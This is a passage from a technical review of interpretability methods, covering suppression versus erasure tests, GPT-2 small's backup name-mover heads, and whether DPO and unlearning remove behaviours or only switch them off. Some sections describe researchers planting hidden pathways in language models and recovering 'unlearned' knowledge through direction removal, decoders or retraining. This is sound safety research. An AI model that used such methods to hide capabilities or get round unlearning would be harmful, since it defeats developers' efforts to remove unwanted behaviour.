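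The growth score counts any larger effect on the output, so it does not separate useful activity from disruption. Rushing and Nanda describe cases of "downstream breakage", in which later components do worse after an ablation. One should therefore check what a newly active component promotes. For example, a refusal feature released from suppression should make a refusal more likely on the relevant prompts and have little effect on unrelated text.

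Matched wrong sets are the best general control, because they cause similar damage elsewhere. A control position serves the same purpose when the intervention targets a single token. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared two neighbouring positions in Gemma 3 where patching changed the activations by about the same amount. Patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and patching the other restored none, whereas general disruption would have affected both.

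An intervention's distance from normal activations is a poor test, by itself, of whether it succeeded legitimately. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the researchers knew exactly which interventions relied on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that succeeded legitimately.

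One proposed alternative is to check activity further downstream. After the intervention, researchers restrict every later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same output, and measure how much of the result disappears. If most of it does, the result depended on abnormal activity. This worked well when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with AUCs from 0.82 to 1.00. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

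The test can also miss suppression. If a gate keeps a neuron inactive on all ordinary prompts, the neuron's normal range is zero, so the test would count its activation after the gate is removed as damage. The test is more informative for targets that are active on some ordinary prompts, such as the "can't answer" features.

Liu and Chen found another danger in interventions trained to produce a particular answer. On the pronoun task, when these interventions pushed single neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of their successes relied mainly on the hidden pathways. A researcher who keeps adjusting an intervention until the suspected behaviour appears may likewise have created that behaviour. It is better to fix the set of components and the replacement value in advance, then test them on new prompts.

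### What a null result means

After removing the circuit they had found, Punzo and colleagues repeated their search on the remaining connections to look for a backup. The best new circuit recovered less than 0.1% of the behaviour in each of the four models. When they removed only the top 20 connections, the best new circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%. They concluded that there was no strong, compact backup, but that there could still be a larger, more diffuse one, or one that different data or a different measure would reveal.

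The set may also have contained something that a backup would need. One of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. A backup that depended on that information could not become active without it. A release test should therefore remove the suspected suppressor but leave the target's likely inputs intact.

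Several other failures can produce the same null result. A second suppressor may be keeping the target silent, or the replacement value may have left the suppression in place. The prompts may also contain too little evidence to activate the target even without a suppressor. In the worked model, B stays silent after A is removed if $t$ is 0. If different components respond on different prompts, averaging across prompts can hide them all. Rushing and Nanda found such variation among neurons in the last layer of Pythia-160M: after they ablated one head, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

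Planting a neuron with a known effect shows how much a null result rules out. Liu and Chen's simplest hidden pathway is a ReLU neuron whose threshold is just above the highest input it receives on any test prompt. For a release test, one can choose the neuron's input direction so that removing the suspected suppressor pushes it over the threshold, then weaken its output until the test no longer finds it. If the test finds planted neurons that raise a logit by 0.5 but misses those that raise it by 0.1, a null result is reasonable evidence against a similar gated component with an effect of 0.5 or more on those prompts. It is little evidence against a weaker component or one that a different suppressor keeps inactive.

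## Telling switching off from proportional opposition in GPT-2's name-prediction heads

Researchers disagree about what the eight backup heads of GPT-2 small do before anyone ablates the name movers. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant heads that take over when the name movers fail. On that account, the name movers suppress the backups by keeping them from activating. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the backups oppose the name movers even before the ablation, which would make the backups the suppressors. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight hardly respond to the ablation.

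A gate and a reactive write gave identical ablation results in the worked model, so removing heads one or two at a time cannot distinguish them. Two finer methods help, one that compares a head's effect under two different conditions and one that weakens a head gradually.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising (patching a corrupted output into a clean run) and denoising (patching a clean output into a corrupted run) measure different effects, because the rest of the model is processing a different prompt in each case.

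Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ the logit difference when the model runs on $a$ but component $M$ has its output from $a'$. Then

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction, which takes four runs to measure:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

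A positive interaction means the component contributes more to the answer when the rest of the model is also processing the clean prompt. A negative one means it contributes less, for example because other components can replace it. This interaction is between a component and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream, rather than between two components as in the worked model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also proved a bound on its size. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ the change in whatever bypasses it, and $\kappa$ the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range in question, then

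$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \kappa$$

Similar prompts therefore produce a small interaction whatever the mechanism, so a small interaction measured on them is weak evidence that components act independently. The noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.51 when the corrupted sentence had three new names, and 0.92 when it only swapped "Mary" and "John".

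### Interactions among the name-prediction heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of sentences, using corrupted sentences with three new names.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
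| 7.9 | S-inhibition | +0.197 | +0.794 | +0.991 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.849 | +0.021 | −0.828 |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but replacing its output in the clean run causes a loss of only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for almost nine tenths of its contribution. For head 9.6, the rest of the model more than compensates, so replacing its output helps the right name. Ranking the heads by noising would therefore put 9.6, a name mover, third from last.

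The S-inhibition heads show the opposite pattern. Head 8.6 is the most important head when measured by noising but appears useless when measured by denoising. Its signal reduces the name movers' attention to "John", and a corrupted sentence with three other names has no "John" for them to attend to. Denoising can miss any suppressor that acts on another component's input, unless the corrupted prompt contains something for that component to read.

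To find which heads are involved, which the interaction with the whole model does not show, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much one head's noising effect changes when they ablate another. The change was positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover. Ablating head 8.6 changed the effect of 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62 and that of 11.10 from −0.83 to −0.41, so both did about half as much harm. A likely reason is that the name movers then copy "Mary" less selectively, which leaves the negative heads less to oppose.

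The backup head 10.2 also shows a positive change when the name movers are missing, but its effect goes from +0.05 to +0.31, so this is a helpful head helping more rather than a harmful head doing less harm. A report of such an interaction should therefore give both effects as well as the difference between them.

Large groups of heads can switch from supporting the correct name to opposing it. The 118 heads outside the published circuit contribute 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact. When the circuit is removed, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

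Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined where the interaction between an S-inhibition head and a name mover could arise. They applied the same four-run formula to pairs of these heads but forced the outputs of both, so the name mover could not react. Changing the S-inhibition head then altered the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The worst-case deviation among individual combinations of outputs had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, but the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because their values were too close to numerical noise.

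So the two heads' contributions are nearly additive once their outputs are fixed. This is compatible with the 2022 account, in which S-inhibition heads change what the name movers write, but the test cannot confirm that account because forcing the outputs blocks this route. In the worked model, the same test would give zero for both the reactive write and the gate. If an ordinary interaction disappears when a researcher forces both outputs, one component had been changing what the other wrote, but the test does not show which.

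### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe the gap between noising and denoising in terms of logic. Suppose component B reads from components A₁ and A₂. They distinguish three arrangements:

- AND: B is active only if A₁ and A₂ both are.
- OR: B is active if at least one of them is.
- ADDER: A₁ and A₂ each add their own amount to B.

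With an AND gate, corrupting either input in a clean run turns B off, so noising finds both connections. Restoring one input in a corrupted run doesn't activate B while the other is still missing, so denoising one at a time finds neither. An OR gate gives the reverse result, because either input is enough to keep B active in the clean run and to activate it in the corrupted one. Both methods find the connections of an ADDER.

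Chen and colleagues therefore search for a circuit by both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. In GPT-2 small's name task, the AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles, while the OR gates joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The labels are reliable only if the two searches keep a similar number of connections. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER connections are mislabelled AND.

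Upstream gating has the form "B unless A", which this scheme doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of the three gates, but none of their definitions includes negation. A suppressor turns an output off when it activates, but in a network of AND and OR gates, activating another input can never do that. An ADDER could represent suppression if one input were negative and B had a threshold, as in version G of the worked model. Their toy ADDER does use a ReLU, but both inputs are positive.

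To see how the labelling would apply to version G, where B writes $\text{ReLU}(t - s)$, suppose the clean prompt supplies both the evidence ($t = 2$) and A's signal ($s = 3$), and the corrupted prompt supplies neither. B then writes 0 on both prompts.

| Input to B | Change in B, noising | Change in B, denoising | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0 | +2 | OR |
| Suppressor A | +2 | 0 | AND |

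The method assigns the two halves of one mechanism to different gates. The AND label would also suggest that B needs A, when A keeps B inactive. Many circuit searches score a connection by KL divergence, which is never negative, so they would not reveal that B became more active when A's signal disappeared. Keeping the sign of the change would help, because if only noising finds a connection, and corrupting it makes the receiving component more active, the connection is a good candidate for "B unless A".

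The label also depends on the prompts. If the corrupted prompt kept the evidence and lacked only A's signal, both searches would find A, and the method would label it an ADDER.

### Earlier explanations of self-repair

The dispute over the backup heads is part of a longer argument about self-repair. Wang and colleagues had found the backups in a single task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named the compensation between whole layers the Hydra effect. Some of it came from late MLP layers that normally erase part of the leading answer but erase less of it after an ablation. McDougall and colleagues then traced part of the repair in the name task to copy suppression.

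Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using text like the models' training data rather than narrow tasks. Repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda found that, besides the final normalisation, a small number of anti-erasure neurons did much of the repair. These neurons cancel a head's output and stop doing so once that output is gone. In one test on Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for a tenth or more of the lost head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where the head mattered most. Different neurons did this on different prompts, and they concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

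They also noticed that the backup heads copy names on ordinary text, without any ablation. This led them to speculate that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. On that view, the name movers gate the backups. As partial support, they found heads that write less when their own output is fed back into their input. However, induction heads did not seem to be repaired at all, so the idea may apply only to some kinds of task.

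### Weakening a component by degrees

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one, and the ablation only removes what they were opposing. An ablation can't distinguish this from a component switching on because it tests only one strength, so they varied the strength.

In their main task, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. They changed the core's activation along the $\lambda$ scale described earlier, where 1 is the intact value, 0 is the midpoint between the two statements' values, and −1 is the partner's value.

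At each strength, they measured how much a later neuron or direction $r$ contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing its activation with the one from the partner statement and recording how much of the verdict disappeared. They then fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A counterweight is a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$, which means it contributes more as the core weakens. A component with a positive slope passes the core's signal on. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B has a slope of −0.73 and an intercept of −0.33 on true statements. According to the line, it works against the right verdict by 1.06 when the core is intact and by 0.33 at the midpoint, and it supports the right verdict by 0.40 at $\lambda = -1$.

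If a component switched on only after the core had failed, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions of 81 later directions at strengths of 1, 0 and −1, then tested the lines at ½ and −½. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

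This shows that the average response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the new strengths, with each point weighted by its precision. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not favour a line over other smooth shapes. The response levelled off outside the range from −1 to 1, so they make no claim about stronger interventions.

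A straight average doesn't rule out switches in individual prompts either. Suppose a component is completely off until the core falls below some strength, then completely on, and that this threshold is spread evenly between 1 and −1 across prompts. Its average contribution, as a share of its full value, is then

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

which is a straight line with a negative slope. The contribution in the intact model is better evidence. A component that is switched off contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$, whereas the Gemma neuron was clearly working against the verdict. For such components, the case for opposition that was there before the ablation is good. Other directions were inactive in the intact model, and for them the averages leave a switch possible.

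The ratio of 52 to 16 may also not hold for components in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They studied one task and read the answer at one position.

### The dose test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the name task with 300 pairs of sentences in which the two names swapped places. They varied name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and checked ten later heads for a response, including the third name mover, 10.0.

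Seven of the ten heads had a reliable, roughly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative. The steepest was −0.886, for head 10.7, the copy suppression head. The next steepest was −0.127.

Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response at first. When Ahmad and colleagues varied 10.7 along with the name movers, the response became straight and its slope grew almost fourfold. Much of what 11.10 reads from the name movers therefore seems to depend on how 10.7 responds in between. An unexplained curve in a dose test may mean that another suppressor is also responding.

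Heads with steeper slopes also tended to have query weights that lined up better with the name movers' output, with a rank correlation of 0.82 over the ten heads. The key and value weights showed no such relation. The name movers therefore probably influence later heads by changing where those heads attend. This blurs the distinction between a gate and a proportional response, because an attention head can be partly gated, and a partly open gate also gave a straight line in the worked model.

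The slopes of the weaker heads are less certain. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurement at full strength, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope. One head in layer 8 gained a reliable slope, even though it cannot react to a change in layer 9.

### Three readings of the backup heads

The measurements agree more closely than the descriptions. The table combines the effects from Vaidyanathan and colleagues with the slopes from Ahmad and colleagues. An effect is how much the logit difference falls when the head's output comes from a corrupted sentence.

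| Backup head | Effect, intact model | Effect, name movers ablated | Slope in the dose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | +0.11 | +0.13 | −0.004 (not reliable) |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | not tested |
| 9.7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | not tested |
| 10.6 | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.012 (not reliable) |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |

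Both methods show the largest responses in heads 11.2 and 10.2 and almost none in 10.1. The effects summed over all eight heads rise by about 1.06 when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues measured a similar rise of 1.11 in the group's direct contribution. These figures are close partly by chance, because a direct contribution leaves out the reactions of later heads. The head-by-head figures show that 11.2 and 10.2 account for about four fifths of the increase, which a group total doesn't show.

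Much of the remaining disagreement comes from definitions:

- **Backup.** Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by how much each contributed after the name movers were gone, not by how much its contribution had grown. A minor name mover that always contributes the same amount would qualify. Head 10.10 looks like one, since its denoising effect of +0.48 is the fourth highest in the model and its noising effect hardly changes.
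- **Dormant.** By Gong and colleagues' definition, a dormant head may already write something in the intact model, as most of the backups do, provided that removing it changes little.
- **Counterweight.** Ahmad and colleagues require only a negative slope. A head that was silent at first and became active in proportion to the loss would have one too. Opposition also requires a negative contribution in the intact model, and among the backups with a reliable slope, only 11.2 clearly has that. Heads 10.2, 10.10 and 11.9 already help the right answer.

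The signs in the last point come from sentences with three new names and could differ for the swapped names Ahmad and colleagues used. Even so, "always opposing" describes heads 10.7 and 11.2 well and most of the other backups poorly.

The steady effects of heads 10.10 and 10.1 are evidence against dormant backups, but the steady effect of head 9.0 is not, because head 9.0 is in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and cannot respond to their outputs.

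The studies also report different results for head 10.6, which gains 0.10 in one and has no reliable slope in the other. They replaced the name movers' outputs with different content, and the dose test left head 10.0 in place, so it is hard to tell which choice explains the difference. Nobody has yet published response curves for individual prompts, which would show any threshold.

### An experiment that could decide

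A better test would use one set of prompts and reduce all three name movers together, in perhaps twenty steps from full strength to zero. At each step, researchers would record every later head's output and its contributions to "Mary" and "John". They would hold the normalisation's scaling factors fixed and plot each prompt separately. The explanations predict different curves for a head's contribution to the right answer:

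| Explanation | Name movers intact | As the name movers weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | near zero, with a very small output | flat, then a rise past a threshold |
| Standing opposition | negative | a steady rise from the start |
| Partly gated name mover | positive but small | a steady rise from the start |
| Independent minor name mover | positive | no change |

Based on the current figures, head 11.2 should show standing opposition, head 10.2 partial gating, and head 10.10 no change. It may be that none of the eight heads is a dormant backup in the strict sense.

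Repeating the test with the name movers writing an unrelated name, instead of nothing, would check Rushing and Nanda's idea of a signal that the job is done. If a backup responds when the name movers write nothing but not when they write the wrong name, any copied name is probably enough to hold it back. If it responds equally in both cases, it must depend on something more specific, such as whether the stream already contains "Mary". There is already some evidence against the general signal. Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers with averages that, as they note, preserve the fact that a head is writing a name, and the backups took over anyway.

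## Checking whether training removed a behaviour or switched it off

Developers often train a finished model further so that it stops doing something, such as writing insults or repeating private facts. If the behaviour disappears, training may have erased it by changing the weights that produced it. Training may instead have gated the behaviour by changing the input to the components that produced it, so that they no longer activate. Or it may have outweighed the behaviour, so that those components still write the same output but others now write against it or promote something else more strongly.

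Researchers can usually compare the trained model with the version from before training, so it is easier to tell whether training removed a behaviour or switched it off than to tell the two forms of suppression apart within a single model.

| | Erased | Gated | Outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the old components | changed | nearly the same | nearly the same |
| Their output on the old prompts | gone or different | near zero | about as before |
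| Their output when given the original model's input | still gone or different | back to normal | about as before |
| Release test | behaviour stays away | behaviour returns and the old components write again | behaviour returns but the old components write no more than before |

The weights are the least reliable evidence in the table, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect. A release test is also harder to run here because training usually adjusts existing components rather than adding a new one, so there may be no single suppressor to remove. Researchers often restore one part of the original model at a time instead.

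### Toxic neurons after preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) argued for gating in GPT-2 Medium. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

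To find the neurons involved, Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream. They used the classifier's weights as a toxic direction and selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors lined up with it best. DPO hardly changed these neurons' weights, and the cosine between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model. But the neurons were less active after DPO because the residual stream had shifted away from the region that activates them.

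The shift came from many earlier neurons that were inactive. Inactive GELU neurons usually have slightly negative activations, as these did, so a change in a neuron's output vector moves the residual stream in the opposite direction. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and training changes its output vector by −0.01 along some direction, the neuron writes 0.001 more along that direction, and ten thousand such neurons would add 10.

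When Lee and colleagues made a few toxic neurons in the trained model easier to activate, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before training. This shows that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that their lower activity caused the original drop in toxicity, since activating them strongly enough might raise toxicity in any version of the model.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether lower activations in toxic neurons explain DPO's effect on toxicity in four models. They set the toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. If the explanation were right, this should have reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did. Their toxicity scores are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues because they come from a different classifier.

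| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Original with all weakened toxic writes patched | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
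| Opposing writes patched as well | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

DPO had slightly shifted activations across all the MLP neurons, so that between 52% and 58% of them wrote less along the toxic direction and the rest wrote more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that wrote less into four groups, according to whether the output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was originally positive or negative. They describe the two groups with vectors pointing towards toxicity as reducing toxicity, and the two with vectors pointing away from it as promoting "anti-toxicity".

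We also need the sign of the activation to separate weaker promotion from stronger opposition, because a neuron whose output vector points away from toxicity still pushes towards it when its activation is negative. Two of the groups originally pushed towards toxicity and now push less, while the other two already pushed against it and now push harder. The last two rows of the table give the total for each pair. Weaker promotion accounts for 81% of the combined fall in GPT-2 Medium, 66% in Gemma, 54% in Mistral and only 14% in Llama.

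These shares are rough because they depend on the order of patching, and because replacing an activation with its average also removes the neuron's response to the particular prompt, which could lower toxicity by itself. Patching all four groups matches or beats DPO in some models, which is unsurprising because the patch leaves out every neuron that DPO moved in the wrong direction.

Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that a few quiet neurons explain the effect. They don't show that opposition explains most of the rest, except perhaps in Llama. In the other three models, the larger part comes from a great many neurons promoting toxicity a little less. That could be a diffuse, partial form of gating, but a neuron can also become quieter because its own input vector has changed. If $k$ and $x$ are a plain neuron's input vector and the stream it reads before training, and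 $k'$ and $x'$ are the same after training, its pre-activation changes by

$$k' \cdot x' - k \cdot x = k \cdot (x' - x) + (k' - k) \cdot x'$$

The first term is gating, and the second is a change in the neuron itself. The high cosine similarities suggest that the change in the neuron is small. Running the original neurons on the trained model's residual stream would measure the two terms separately.

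Later work also found that the toxic neurons matter less than they first seemed to. In *GloSS over Toxicity*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that amplifying toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised toxicity quickly, but suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08. This asymmetry would explain how Lee and colleagues could restore toxicity through a few neurons that accounted for only a small part of its disappearance.

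The findings may not apply to other kinds of preference training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six methods in three model architectures. DPO often made preferences harder to read from the activations with a linear classifier, while two other methods tended to make this easier. Two more left the model's internal geometry largely unchanged.

### Stored knowledge or its retrieval

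Unlearning is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* whether unlearning changes the stored knowledge or only how the model retrieves it. On a common view, the output vectors of MLP neurons store facts, and their activations determine which facts the model retrieves.

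They applied two unlearning methods to LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, using ten well-known concepts for each model. They then restored parts of the original model, typically five neighbouring layers at a time. Their recovery score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}$$

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's logits. A score of 1 means full recovery.

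| Restored from the original model | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| MLP output vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | above 0.3 |
| MLP activations, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| MLP activations and attention outputs | above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues concluded that unlearning had changed retrieval and left the stored knowledge in place. The first row is weak evidence for this, because restoring a neuron's output vector does nothing if the neuron stays inactive. The third row is more informative, because the unlearned model's own output vectors came close to reproducing the original logits when given the right activations, so training can't have damaged them much.

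But the restored activations came from a model that knew the answer, and activations this close to the output may already contain it. *TULIP* (2026) reports that a model that never learned a fact can read it out equally well from the later states of a model that did. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), the original model saw multiple-choice questions with the options in a different order, and the unlearned model that received its activations chose the letter that was correct for the original model's order. Patching only the last few positions left the unlearned model to process the question itself, and for two unlearning methods this recovered nothing. The experiment by Hong and colleagues therefore shows that the last step of retrieval survived, but not that the unlearned model could still work out the answer.

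Patching in the opposite direction avoids much of this problem. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) patches activations into the original model, first from a model that never saw the data and then from the unlearned model. It counts only layers where the first model's activations clearly harm the prediction. If the unlearned model's activations do as much harm, the knowledge is missing from that layer. If they do almost no harm, the unlearned model still computes what the original needs to give the answer.

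Another approach is to train a new decoder on the unlearned model's intermediate activations. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a separate decoder for each layer on some of the forgotten questions and tested it on others. In one example, three unlearned versions of LLaMA2-7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but decoders at layer 28 recovered the correct answer, 2005, from all three. They also proved that the output can reveal nothing about information in the last hidden state if that information lies along a direction that shifts every logit equally.

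A trained decoder can use information that the model itself ignores, so its success doesn't show that a mechanism for giving the answer is still intact. Its success does rule out complete erasure, provided the same decoder fails on a model that never saw the data. This result fits *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), which found that activations stayed very similar through the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that.

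### What a restored behaviour proves

The best evidence that a behaviour survived comes from restoring it without retraining the model or copying in activations from the original. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a model trained to unlearn facts about fictional authors. When the prompt included the opening words of the answer but not the author's name, the model still supplied the right name, with a leakage score of about 0.9. Training had mostly suppressed the phrasing of the answer and left the model's knowledge of the name largely intact.

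The unlearning method RMU disturbs a model's internal activations on unwanted topics. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that Arditi and Chughtai recovered much of the lost knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations. They suggested that the trained model detects the topic and adds a large vector that overwrites what later layers read, which would be upstream gating. *Representational Inertia* supports this explanation. Removing a direction computed from the unlearned model alone recovered part of the lost accuracy, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

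Training can also cause gating by accident. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied two small R1 reasoning models that had become less safe after reasoning training. Removing neurons associated with reasoning made them safer, but removing random neurons did not. A release test would give this result if reasoning had kept the safety behaviour from activating. However, removing reasoning neurons may also reduce harmful answers just by making the model less capable, so one should check that it still answers harmless questions well.

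A restored behaviour must also be selective to count as evidence that training only switched it off. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers by restoring features associated with the forgotten class and measuring whether the classifier recognises that class again. Pushing the activations towards "cat" could make a classifier label everything a cat, even if it could no longer tell cats from dogs. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) therefore requires a recovered detector to distinguish inputs that contain the feature from inputs that don't.

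Retraining is the hardest kind of restoration to interpret, because it may teach the behaviour again. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) took a Yi-6B model that had undergone unlearning and retrained it once on all the data it was meant to forget. With some unlearning methods, accuracy on that data returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. They accurately call such forgetting reversible, but the result alone doesn't show how much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

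In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) could check what survived unlearning because they used two-layer networks with readable weights. The networks learned to recognise several combinations of inputs and then unlearned one of them, the target. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the target; the task vector method, which subtracts a weight change that had strengthened the target; and distillation, which trains a new network to imitate the old one on everything else.

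| Unlearning method | Cosine distance between old and new encoding | Median epochs to recover, target data | Runs that recovered within 60 epochs, unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

A distance of 0 means the encoding is unchanged, and a distance of 1 means nothing of its direction remains. Retraining on the target restored recognition in every run, including those where distillation had replaced the encoding. Retraining on unrelated data restored it only where the old encoding was still there, so recovery from unrelated data is much better evidence that the encoding survived.

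Relearning speed can also help, if there is a model that never learned the material to compare with. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a language model relearned forgotten facts faster than it learned matched new ones. But slow relearning doesn't prove erasure. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with models retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. The unlearned models recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the retrained ones on photographs of faces, but recovered the forgotten class less on handwritten digits. Erasure alone would make the two kinds of model about equal, so something in the unlearned models may have been hindering the new training.

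In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so the retraining doesn't teach the tested answers again, and any improvement on them must come from information still in the weights. For facts from the original training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

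That percentage somewhat overstates how much survived, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model, where the recovery rate was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never learned the birthdays got up to 31.2% right, so if the original model knew nearly all of them, these two methods left little that the test could recover.

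They also checked the test on a model they knew still contained the birthdays. They had trained only the first half of its layers to learn the birthdays, then only the second half to hide them. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other hidden birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test works because undoing the suppression of some facts also undoes it for the others. If training had suppressed each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some might leave the rest hidden, and the test would wrongly suggest that they were gone.
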